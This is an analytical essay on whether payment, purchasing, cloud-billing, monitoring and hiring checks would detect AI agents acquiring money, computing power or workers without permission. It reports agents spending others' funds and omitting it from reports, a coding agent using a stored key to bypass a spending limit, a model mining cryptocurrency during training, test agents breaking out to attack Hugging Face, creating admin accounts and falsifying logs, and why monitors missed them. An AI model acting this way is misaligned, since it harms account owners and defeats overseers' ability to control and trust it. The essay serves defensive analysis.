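Davidovic and Tourpe trace fraud scoring from the if-then rules that American Express used in the 1980s to the neural networks of the 1990s, which could adapt as payment patterns changed. In the 2000s, payment companies began to map relationships between accounts and devices, and in the 2010s they added biometrics. Throughout this time, a person started each payment. From this, Davidovic and Tourpe conclude that traditional fraud models rely on patterns of human behaviour and become ineffective when agents initiate transactions.

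They give no data for that conclusion, and it is probably too strong. When an agent makes the purchase, banks can no longer use typing rhythm as a warning sign, and speed becomes much less useful. But they can still see the amount, the seller, the delivery address and any link to earlier fraud. In July 2025, LexisNexis Risk Solutions traced a ring, working mainly from South Korea and Japan, that was testing stolen cards issued by banks in several countries. Each bank could see only the attempts on its own cards, while LexisNexis could link attempts across all of them. This would have worked about as well whether a person or an agent had entered the card numbers.

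Banks can also retrain their models if they have examples to train them on. LexisNexis Risk Solutions recorded fewer than 1,000 agent events in January 2025. Across its whole network, 1.6% of transactions were attacks by people. At that rate, 1,000 agent events would have included about 16 attacks, far too few for a model to learn how malicious agents behave. Crowdfund Insider reported that the year's agent traffic showed no indication of malicious intent.

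Fixed rules seem safer because software applies them in the same way to every customer, but people choose the limits, and they chose most of them with human customers in mind. Davidovic and Tourpe count sanctions screening among these rules, along with velocity checks, which limit how many payments an account can make in a given time. A bank that allows ten payments an hour will block an authorised agent that needs to make a hundred. If it raises the limit to a hundred, a thief who takes over the account can also make a hundred. A fixed limit does not drift as a moving baseline does, but the bank may relax it for the same reason.

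### How much traffic comes from agents?

LexisNexis Risk Solutions says that agent transactions, nearly all of them card payments at online shops, rose 450% between the first and last quarters of 2025. Biometric Update reports that, by the company's count, they rose by more than another 750% in the first half of 2026. The company sells tools for handling this traffic, and its percentages don't show how many transactions there were.

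The network handled 20.0 billion payments in 2025, or about 1.7 billion a month. As a rough estimate, if it recorded 1,000 agent events a month in the first quarter, growth of 450% would bring that to 5,500 by the last quarter, or about one for every 300,000 payments. If the first-quarter figure were ten times higher, the ratio would still be only one in 30,000. If the growth reported for 2026 started from 5,500, there would have been about 47,000 agent events a month by mid-2026, or one for every 36,000 payments at 2025 volume.

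The true share could be considerably higher, because the company can count only the agents it recognises. BioCatch says most banks lack the tools to recognise most agent activity as it happens. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but agents that use ordinary browsers are hard to recognise.

If the estimate is even roughly right, agents have barely changed the baseline for card payments. A bank could still treat every payment it knows comes from an agent as unusual, and hold it or check with the customer. Some banks do something similar. Biometric Update quotes an executive at LexisNexis Risk Solutions as saying that a global financial institution identified agents on its platform and stopped them from making sensitive transactions. Mastercard says shopping by agents is still in the pilot phase for many banks and retailers.

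This option may not last. The same executive says agent transactions more than doubled in the most recent quarter. If they doubled every quarter from one in 36,000, they would reach 1% of payments in a little over two years. Holding one payment in a hundred would annoy many of a bank's customers.

### What a declined sale costs

A seller who turns away a legitimate agent loses a sale and perhaps a customer. Suppose that an agent orders goods for $100 that cost the seller $80. If the order is honest, she earns $20. If the card is stolen and the bank reverses the payment, she loses the $80. Write p for the probability of fraud. Her expected profit from accepting the order is

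(1 − p) × $20 − p × $80

which is positive as long as p is below 20%. In the earlier example of a supplier with 1,000 automated purchases a month, 17% of the flagged purchases were illicit. If this seller could not review the alerts, she would make more money by accepting every flagged order than by refusing them all.

Sellers with higher margins can tolerate even more fraud. A cloud provider that spends $40 to supply $100 worth of computing would break even at a fraud probability of 60%. The real limits are lower, because card networks charge fees for reversed payments and a seller with too many reversals may lose the right to take cards. But a buyer who pays with his own money poses no risk of fraud, so the seller has no financial reason to refuse him, whatever he intends to do with the purchase.

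The strength of the pressure to approve agents' purchases is hard to judge, because there seem to be no published figures on how often banks and sellers wrongly decline them. BioCatch does warn banks, however, that blocking every agent would deny customers the automation they are starting to expect. Platforms that earn a fee on each sale also want payments to go through. Davidovic and Tourpe report that ChatGPT's built-in checkout began charging 4% on agent-led purchases in early 2026.

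A bank would, however, be slower to relax its checks if it had to refund every customer whose agent paid the wrong person. Davidovic and Tourpe find that the law on liability is unsettled, because existing rules make it hard to separate unauthorised use from a customer's negligence when an agent misdirects money. Until courts or regulators decide who pays, each bank and seller can hope that the loss will fall on someone else.

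### Following money through accounts

Anti-money-laundering monitoring covers a longer period than fraud scoring. A bank's software compares an account's activity with fixed rules and with what the customer said the account was for. An analyst investigates each alert, and if she remains suspicious, the bank files a report with a government agency. Separately, the bank screens names against sanctions lists, usually before releasing a payment.

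One traditional warning sign is money that leaves an account almost as soon as it arrives, because launderers often move funds through several accounts to hide their origin. Agents could make this pattern common among honest customers. Davidovic and Tourpe describe agents that would keep moving a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest. Others would choose the cheapest route for a foreign payment, whether through large banks, local partners or digital tokens, and convert currencies when the rate is good. A company that used all of these services would move money quickly through many accounts for purely commercial reasons.

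Davidovic and Tourpe also worry that agents built on similar models will react to the same signal at the same moment, which could leave payment systems congested or short of cash. The same behaviour could flood a bank's analysts with alerts on a day when interest rates change.

Other evidence should hold up better, especially what banks know about the account that receives the money. LexisNexis Risk Solutions runs a data-sharing scheme founded by two British banks that now has 13 members. They upload more than 750,000 confirmed or suspected signs of fraud a year, up from 10,000. They look in particular for mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. According to the company, about one in three of the founders' alerts in 2020 identified a real mule. At that rate, analysts would have a manageable list to check. A payment to a known mule account stands out even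 if the agent making it otherwise behaves normally. The scheme helps much less against a new plan that uses accounts nobody has reported.

Checks can also come too late. A report that reaches investigators days later may help them convict a launderer, but by then a buyer may already have the goods. Davidovic and Tourpe want people to approve high-risk and high-value payments before an agent can complete them, since some payments cannot be reversed. They also cite a Bank of England warning that waiting for approval could leave a firm short of cash when it needs it.

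### Purchasing rules inside the company

The company that employs an agent is better placed than its bank to spot a dangerous transaction, because the company can find out what it needs to buy. Most large companies have rules for checking purchases. They keep a list of approved suppliers, and a manager has to sign off any order above a certain amount. The employee who places an order can't also approve the payment or record the delivery. Before the company pays, someone checks that the order, delivery record and invoice match.

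Software can enforce the supplier list against an agent at least as strictly as against a person. Separation of duties is more fragile, because it relies on two employees having to conspire, or make the same mistake, for a false payment to go through. Davidovic and Tourpe describe warehouse systems that detect an incoming delivery, find the bill for it and start the payment, so one system does several of the tasks that are meant to be separate. A company could divide these tasks between two agents, but if both run on the same model, a misleading document that fools the first may well fool the second, for the reason Catalini and colleagues give against using AI systems to check one another.

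Spending thresholds depend on a manager reading the orders that exceed them. A manager who approves five server orders a year can read each one. If an AI agent sends her fifty a day, she will probably start approving them without reading them, or ask for a higher threshold.

Matching documents works well against invented invoices and missing goods. It does not help if the agent ordered something the company never needed and the supplier delivered it as ordered. Rented servers are harder still to check, because nothing physical arrives. The only delivery record is a log of how long the servers ran, which looks the same whether or not the company wanted the job. Someone at the company has to compare the log with a list of approved jobs, a kind of fixed reference that the cloud provider lacks.

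Companies still seem to leave most of these decisions to people, which fits the low use of AI in sourcing that Bonney and colleagues found. Davidovic and Tourpe say the use of agents in payments is early and limited, and that people typically still review and finalise purchases. In corporate treasury, which manages a company's cash, they mostly point to trials. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that general-purpose AI models could maintain a cash reserve and put urgent payments first without special training. Citi and Ant International have tested a tool meant to reduce the cost of protecting a business against currency movements.

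The law firm Hogan Lovells expects some systems to require a person's final confirmation for each purchase and others to allow "set and forget" buying, particularly for subscriptions, repeat orders and cheaper items. Human approval would then last longest for large or unfamiliar purchases. That helps a defender worried about one conspicuous order, but it helps much less if Karnofsky is right that AI systems could do well enough with a modest amount of property.

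### Whether agents respect the limits they are given

A company can tell its agent not to exceed a budget, or it can have separate payment software refuse anything above the budget. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) gives a good reason to choose the separate software. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases in which a model uses tools to trade, give financial advice, set wages or set prices, and can break a rule, deceive someone, discriminate or misuse private information. In some cases the user asks for the violation, in others another character pushes for it, and in others the model simply has a target to meet.

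All eight models violated the constraints, at rates ranging from 8.5% of actions for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest rate, at 10.7%. When nobody asked for a violation, the models still violated the constraints in 10.1% to 29.5% of their actions.

One test limited how much of a portfolio an agent could put into a single risky asset. None of the models exceeded the limit when the user asked them to. When they had only a target for returns, one exceeded the limit in 92% of cases, another in 94%, and two more in over 30%. A company that screened its agents' instructions for improper requests would have missed these violations.

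Ling and colleagues also ran the models with memory for 30 consecutive periods, raising the target after every ten. In the portfolio task, all eight models kept to the limit for the first ten periods. In the next ten, they broke it 87.5% of the time on average. When the target stayed the same, they never broke it. The higher targets were impossible to reach with permitted trades, so the experiment shows what agents do when they must either fail or cheat, and is weaker evidence about agents with reasonable goals. Outside the portfolio task, three of the eight models never paid less than the legal minimum wage, even when their cost target required it.

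The sudden change is worrying for anyone who monitors agents. A baseline from the first ten periods would have shown perfect compliance, and a monitor watching for a gradual rise in violations would have noticed only after most of the agents had switched. EconSafeBench's results are only indirect evidence about purchasing, because it does not test budgets, supplier lists or payment approvals, and its eight models do not include the most capable ones of late 2026. Still, the results suggest that an agent's good record under an easy target is weak evidence of how it will behave under a hard one.

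### The test tokens

Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a report by OpenAI that one of its own models spent funds without the owner's permission. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency as part of a permitted training task. To finish, it had to run a program on Sepolia, a public network where developers test software before using it with real money. This required a small amount of the network's test tokens. When the model could not get any from the usual free sources, it spent tokens from someone else's account.

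The tokens had no monetary value. In its written reasoning, the model briefly questioned whether using them was ethical, then decided they were effectively abandoned and worthless. It left the source of the funds out of its final report on the task. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September. The company concluded in its report that a model may decide for itself that an action is harmless and go ahead without asking the account's owner.

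Nobody lost money, and a single case cannot show how often models do this. It is still useful because the model had a legitimate task and lacked one small resource. It was not trying to steal for its own sake or to hide a larger plan. The payment checks described above would have had little information to act on, because a test network has no bank to verify customers and the amount was tiny. The network accepted the transaction as valid.

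Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI plans safeguards to prevent live internet access in cases like this one. That should work for training tasks that do not need the internet, but a business cannot cut off an agent whose job is to buy things. It could instead use an older accounting control, comparing the money an agent spent with the money it received. In this case, the model had no tokens of its own but had paid for a transaction, so the two figures would not have matched. The comparison has to use the network's records, because the model's account of the task omitted the source of the payment.

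## Would unauthorised use of computing power and system access be noticed?

An AI agent has to pay for goods from a shop, but it can often use computing power without buying anything. If it has the login for a company's cloud account, it can start forty servers without entering a card number or passing an identity check, and the company gets the bill later. Stopping the servers depends on someone noticing that the account is doing work nobody ordered.

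### Four places to look

Most cloud customers check their bill, and many set a budget that alerts them when spending passes a certain level. Both can reveal unauthorised use too late. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service can take up to 24 hours to add usage to its billing data, which its budget controls also rely on. A usage dashboard, which counts requests or running machines, may reveal it sooner, but only if somebody checks the dashboard and it covers the resources being misused.

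Access logs list what each credential is used for. A credential is anything that proves permission to a computer system, such as a password or an API key (the secret string a program presents when it uses a paid service). Amazon's log records the start of a server or a call to an AI model within minutes, so a customer who sets alerts on the log can react almost a day sooner than one who waits for spending data. Network alerts, which do not depend on cost, come from firewalls and similar tools that check each connection against rules about where a machine may connect.

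The crop-forecast company could find its forty unwanted servers in several of these records. Its access log would record them within minutes, and their cost would appear the next day. The firewall would raise an alert only if the servers contacted something its rules forbid.

Any of these records can also have gaps. In November 2025, OpenAI made a configuration error while reorganising part of its software and lost some of the audit logs it publishes for customers. A second fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of log entries. It opened an investigation on 19 February 2026, after customers complained. For about three months, a customer who searched those logs for misuse might have wrongly concluded that there had been none.

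### When agents hold the keys

Once agents start servers every day, someone reading the access log can tell from a new entry that an agent had a valid credential, but not whether its principal wanted the job. Every agent also needs credentials, so adding agents creates more copies that a thief could find.

Stolen credentials have also become easier to turn into money. A thief who wanted to mine cryptocurrency on someone else's cloud account had to start servers and keep them running for days. InfoQ points out that a thief can make money from a stolen AI model key immediately by reselling access to the model, without running any servers. The owner then sees only more calls to a model that the company may already use heavily, rather than unfamiliar servers.

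Spending can escape an account owner's notice even when nobody has stolen access. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes what the coding agent Codex did after using up the allowance in a customer's subscription. It wrote a small program that read the customer's API key from a file and continued at metered prices, which cost $453 in one day. The customer found the charges on the billing dashboard. They were missing from Codex's own request log because a separate program had made the calls. The customer had set a monthly limit of $600, but OpenAI's system used it only to trigger a notification and let the month's total reach $812.

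This is one customer's account, but as with the test tokens, the owner needed a record that the agent had not produced.

### When the bill raises the alarm

Customers with small, steady bills can easily notice unauthorised use because it makes their bill jump. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its keys and ran up $14,000 in one day using Anthropic's Claude models, and the agency learned of it from the charge. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a similar case involving three developers in Mexico. In February 2026, someone used their key to run Google's models for two days. According to a Reddit post by one of the developers, the resulting bill was about 455 times their usual monthly bill.

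An agent can cause the same shock without theft. In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon account and told it to scan a hobbyists' computer network by a deadline. The agent rented five large servers and then repeatedly copied the whole setup. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

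In all three cases, the owner had spent the money before seeing the charge. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the agency's case, recommends that companies prevent agents' accounts from renting expensive types of machine. Such a limit does not depend on a baseline, so it works from an agent's first day. But it would also block the crop-forecast agent that takes sixty machines for an hour to test a new model, and someone would have to decide whether to grant an exception.

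A high bill is a much weaker sign of unauthorised use in companies that use agents heavily. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that an agent needs between 5 and 30 times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge for their models) as a chatbot for each task. In a survey by WitnessAI, 68% of American companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, and a third said that this happened mostly or always. Uber reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding within four months. A finance department that expects overruns will probably check whether a team has used its agents too much before it considers theft.

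### Three weeks at METR

METR, the evaluation organisation, lost far more than the small firms did and took much longer to notice. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, which a software fault left open to the public for several days. An attacker found the server and took an API key for publicly available models. METR (2026) estimates that the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks, or roughly $28,600 a day, which is twice the amount that the agency noticed within a day.

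METR gives three reasons for the delay. First, its staff were used to evaluations that consume enormous numbers of tokens, and to odd error messages from models under test. They had already seen many harmless errors like those that appeared when the developer's system began refusing requests because the account was making too many. Second, METR's dashboard did not show these refused requests to all of its users. Third, the developer had granted the access for free, so METR would not receive a bill, and keys of this kind could not have a spending limit.

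The first reason is that METR's legitimate use was so large and irregular that a big theft was hard to see, as with the company whose erratic spending hid an extra $5,000 a week. For a sense of scale, METR later spent roughly $400,000 worth of credits on one investigation in the summer of 2026, two thirds of what the thief took.

But the missing bill probably also mattered, and it is impossible to tell from this case how much each factor contributed. A monthly invoice might not have helped, since the theft lasted only three weeks, but a daily spending alert very likely would have. METR has since added such alerts where the developer's system allows them, begun monitoring for unusual use of keys, and tried to eliminate meaningless alerts.

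METR recognised the theft only when it realised that no evaluation accounted for the increase in usage. The crop-forecast company could make the same check by comparing its usage with a list of approved jobs. METR could have made this check on the first day if someone had been responsible for matching usage to evaluations.

The theft supports the claim that heavy, varied use can hide a large diversion of computing power. But because the attacker was a person or group outside METR, the theft is not evidence about what AI systems would try to do.

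### Mining on Alibaba's training servers

Developers at Alibaba, by contrast, heard about a problem with an agent called ROME quickly enough to be called together early one morning, but then misunderstood it. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the servers training ROME. Some of the traffic probed the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

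The developers first treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder. The violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The developers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their records of ROME's activity and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. Without being instructed to in any of its tasks, ROME had diverted some of the training chips to mining and, in one case, opened a connection that would have allowed remote access.

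A firewall was well placed to catch this because a training server has few legitimate reasons to contact the outside world and no legitimate reason to mine cryptocurrency. The developers note that their first signal did not come from the metrics they use to track training. Training keeps the chips busy anyway, so a dashboard that showed only chip usage might have looked normal.

The firewall alert showed that something was wrong on certain machines, but the developers needed the agent's own activity records to work out the cause. A cloud provider that received the same alert would usually not have those records. It could see that a customer's server was contacting a forbidden address, but it would have to ask the customer why.

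The developers think the mining was a side effect of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Their short description of the incident does not include how long the mining went on before the firewall caught it or how much computing power it used, so the case is much more useful for understanding how the alarm worked than how quickly it went off.

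### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had disabled some of the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

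METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass anyway.

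OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier chances the company had to intervene. On 12 May, the agents left their first messages for each other in a shared store meant for downloading software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many points on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

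The agents then used the store so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigated and found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the store offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and allowed cyber evaluations to resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

The attack on Hugging Face followed from 11 to 13 July, without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of access permissions. This came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems and was not part of the Hugging Face break-in. While following up that alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face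 had already done so, and OpenAI then realised that its own agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident, so this timeline depends on OpenAI's own account. However, the company had little to gain by inventing warnings it had ignored.

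The first monitoring alert came within a day of the agents gaining administrator access to the store, but the people who received it judged the activity tolerable. A more sensitive detector would therefore have made little difference at that stage. ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, so a port sweep may have seemed part of the exercise, though it would have been alarming anywhere else. OpenAI had also given many of its research jobs the same credential for the store, which makes it hard to tell one agent from another in the access log.

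Hugging Face noticed sooner than OpenAI. It went public within five days of the first break-in, and Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that the company called its own AI integral to detecting and investigating the attack. Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack on its servers, whereas OpenAI had set up thousands of agents to carry out attacks.

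### Resources that nobody sold

The agents did not buy what they used. They found credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, ran code on Hugging Face's machines and took over a testing application that another company's customer was hosting. Later they set up equipment in OpenAI's own cloud account. The financial and purchasing checks never applied, because no bank had a customer to verify and no seller had an order to approve.

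This case weakens the first premise of the chokepoint argument, that whoever makes a dangerous plan must get resources from someone who could refuse. Hugging Face could have refused only if it had known who was using the credentials. When agents can steal access, the chokepoint moves from the seller to whoever issues, protects and cancels credentials. The agents in this case were unusually good at breaking into systems, and a less skilled agent would still have to buy or rent most of what it needed.

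Defenders also need records that the agents cannot alter. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. This figure does not describe OpenAI's agents in general, because the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR had access to were chosen from agents that used the message board. OpenAI, however, reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Network records from a separate machine, such as the firewall's log in Alibaba's case, would be much harder for an agent to change.

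Reading the records afterwards was expensive. Fortune (2026) reports that by early August OpenAI had used AI models to search more than 7 billion logs and had spent 3 million hours of chip time on the investigation. Experts valued the chip time at between $4 million and $15 million. A company could hardly afford to examine all of its agents' work this closely on a routine basis. METR also had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

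OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. It says the current system would have called in its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for. The change to its response rules may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, they could let it continue without having to prove that it was harmless.

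A cloud provider could not copy all of this. OpenAI can read its own agents' reasoning and stop its own experiments, but a provider hosting a customer's agent can usually do neither. It would also hesitate to shut down a paying customer's business over an alert it did not yet understand.

### Could agents keep running without permission?

The longer an AI system's unauthorised use of computing power or system access goes unnoticed, the more the AI could do with it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of rogue deployments, METR's term for sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The report was a pilot study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March.

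Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information on how it used and monitored them. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and the results of a red-team exercise at Anthropic, in which testers acted as attackers to look for weaknesses. It then asked whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

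METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one highly robust, meaning able to keep running while the company tried to find and stop it. METR expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies had considerable influence over the evidence. Any of them could have left the study before approving the release of its private information, and METR would not have named it. They could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly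 defensible nor very relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR describes this lack of approval rights as an improvement on earlier arrangements. Overall, the published report is more likely to understate problems than to exaggerate them.

The Hugging Face incident does not quite fit METR's definition, because OpenAI had started the agents and given them a task. But nobody had authorised the message board or the attack, and the people in charge learned of the attack only a week after it ended. Most of the activity died down when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, which suggests that it depended on OpenAI's evaluation to keep going.

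On 19 July, agents running on a different model found leftover material from the earlier attack in OpenAI's package store and used it to regain administrator access. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The earlier agents had not kept themselves running, but what they left behind still gave access to the system. A company that counts only running agents would miss this.

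The theft at METR gives a rough idea of how much model use can go unnoticed in a busy organisation. It is not a direct estimate for a rogue deployment, because the thief used public models through an ordinary connection. A rogue deployment of an unreleased model would have to use its developer's servers, or copy the model and run it elsewhere. On the developer's servers, it would be hidden among the largest and most varied legitimate use of AI anywhere.

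### The cases that nobody reports

| Case | What was normal there | What raised the alarm | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's stolen keys | A bill of $10 to $15 a month | A charge of $14,000 | About a day |
| The agent that scanned a network | A job that a $5 server could do | A charge of $6,531 | A day |
| METR's stolen key | Heavy, irregular use and no bill | Usage that belonged to no evaluation | About three weeks |
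| ROME | Busy chips, but restricted connections | Firewall alerts | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agents | Agents attacking software as a test | A port sweep, a crash, then unusual use of permissions | About three weeks from the first monitoring alert to a lasting stop |

Owners noticed within a day when normal use was small and they had to pay for the excess, but took about three weeks when normal use was heavy or already looked dangerous. Five incidents are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many other ways, including the skill of whoever was responsible. But the pattern is what one would expect if integration weakens alarms that depend on quantity. Rules about which connections or jobs a system should have remained useful even in busy organisations, if somebody acted on them.

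The comparison leaves out every incident that nobody noticed, and those are unlikely to resemble the ones in the table. Suppose there are 200 thefts of computing power. In half of them, the victim's small bill jumps a hundredfold. In the other half, the victim's usage already varies so much that the theft hardly shows. If victims notice 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, 100 thefts come to light, and 90 of them involve a sharp jump in the bill. Someone who read only the reports would conclude that a theft of computing power almost always shows up in the bill, although half of the thefts went unnoticed.

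Some victims also have more reason than others to publicise an incident. The developers in Mexico wanted Google to reduce their bill, so publicity could help them. A company that lost free credits, or found its own agents misbehaving, would gain less by telling anyone. METR and OpenAI published detailed accounts, but others may not have disclosed similar incidents.

Outsiders sometimes notice unauthorised use. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. The edits were hard to overlook because the site was so quiet and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The same number of edits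 on a busy site under ordinary names might never have attracted attention.

Organisations can learn something about misuse that goes unnoticed by staging harmless misuse of their own systems and counting how often their staff catch it. The exercise at Anthropic was similar, and OpenAI is adding automated tests that regularly check whether its controls still work. Unlike a collection of news reports, such tests include the misuse that staff miss, so they can produce a detection rate, though only for the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

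## Is hiring people still a barrier when AI systems recruit and pay them?

An AI agent can rent servers and send money, but it needs people to do physical work, and they can refuse. The crop-forecast company's agent might hire someone to install weather sensors in a field. That person will see the equipment and the field, and will probably ask who is paying.

A worker can refuse an obviously dangerous job, such as cutting the lock off a stranger's gate, without knowing who ordered it. If the job looks innocent, she has no reason to refuse unless she knows something about its purpose. To make a useful report to the police, she also needs to say who hired her, or at least how they reached her. Payroll entries, tax forms and bank transfers can show who hired her even if she never asks, but they help only if they lead to a real employer and somebody has a reason to look at them.

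### How much of hiring AI already does

The Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, found in its 2025 Talent Trends survey that 43% of organisations used AI for personnel work, up from 26% a year earlier. Among those that used it in recruiting, 66% used it to help write job descriptions, 44% to screen CVs and 29% to communicate with applicants. A company can use AI for all three tasks and still have a person make every hiring decision.

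Some employers also let AI conduct interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, describes an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some spoke to a human interviewer, some to an AI, and some could choose. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI. Only about 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine. However, the applicants were applying through an established recruitment firm and might have been warier of an unfamiliar employer.

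### Businesses with an AI manager and human staff

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents with real money, has let agents make job offers too. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them jobs after one call of five to 15 minutes. Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that disclosing it would deter good candidates.

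The company put an AI agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café that opened in April 2026. According to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), Mona set up electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits and opened accounts with wholesalers. The Standard's *An experimental cafe run by AI opens in Stockholm* reports that Mona also hired two people after phone interviews. One of them first thought the job advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April.

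People still had the final say over important staffing decisions. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own attendance policy. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Fortune (2026) also reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. An agent acting without anyone's permission would have to find a person or company willing to be the employer before it could offer a job like this.

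Paying staff is also expensive for an agent that earns little. Within weeks of opening, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its budget of over $21,000, though much of the spending was on setup. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was selling fewer than ten items or orders on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost as much as the café took in, or more. Andon Labs can cover such losses, but an unauthorised agent would need another source of money.

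The café's staff did question strange instructions. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they said the eggs would probably explode. They later put its oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. The baristas could tell these orders were foolish without knowing Mona's plans, but a harmful order that made practical sense would have been much harder to spot.

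People hired for a single task have even less information to judge by. In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs describes how its office agent, Bengt, hired a man called Vadim to assemble a gym. Bengt gave him instructions by phone, watched him through a camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. It never told him that it was an AI or that it was watching. Vadim had guessed that it was an AI because it "sounded like a bot", and he did the work anyway.

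Vadim's decision was reasonable, since assembling a gym is harmless whoever orders it. Andon Labs intends to make Bengt disclose both facts next time. That would be fairer to workers, but Vadim's reaction gives little reason to think disclosure would make them more suspicious. According to the blog ProgKids, Bengt had earlier received eight rejections on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Bengt had not told those workers that it was an AI either, so they may have had other reasons for turning it down.

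### Profiles, postings and paid work

Agents can also hire strangers through a marketplace built for the purpose. RentAHuman opened in February 2026, and by December its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. The number doesn't show how many of those people have worked. In his profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, which is four cents per user per month.

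Far fewer people seem to have been paid. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February, which offered 12,049 places for workers. Customers had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded. The paper gives conflicting totals for filled places, and even the highest, 295, is 2.4% of the places offered. These figures come from the site's first weeks, so they may understate its later business.

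Most of the customers were not clearly agents either. People posted about two thirds of the tasks through the ordinary web page, assuming none of these customers were automated browsers. The other 99 tasks came through connections meant for software, which people can also use. RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 customers as human, including all 99 who used the software connections, so workers could not reliably tell whether a person or an agent was hiring them.

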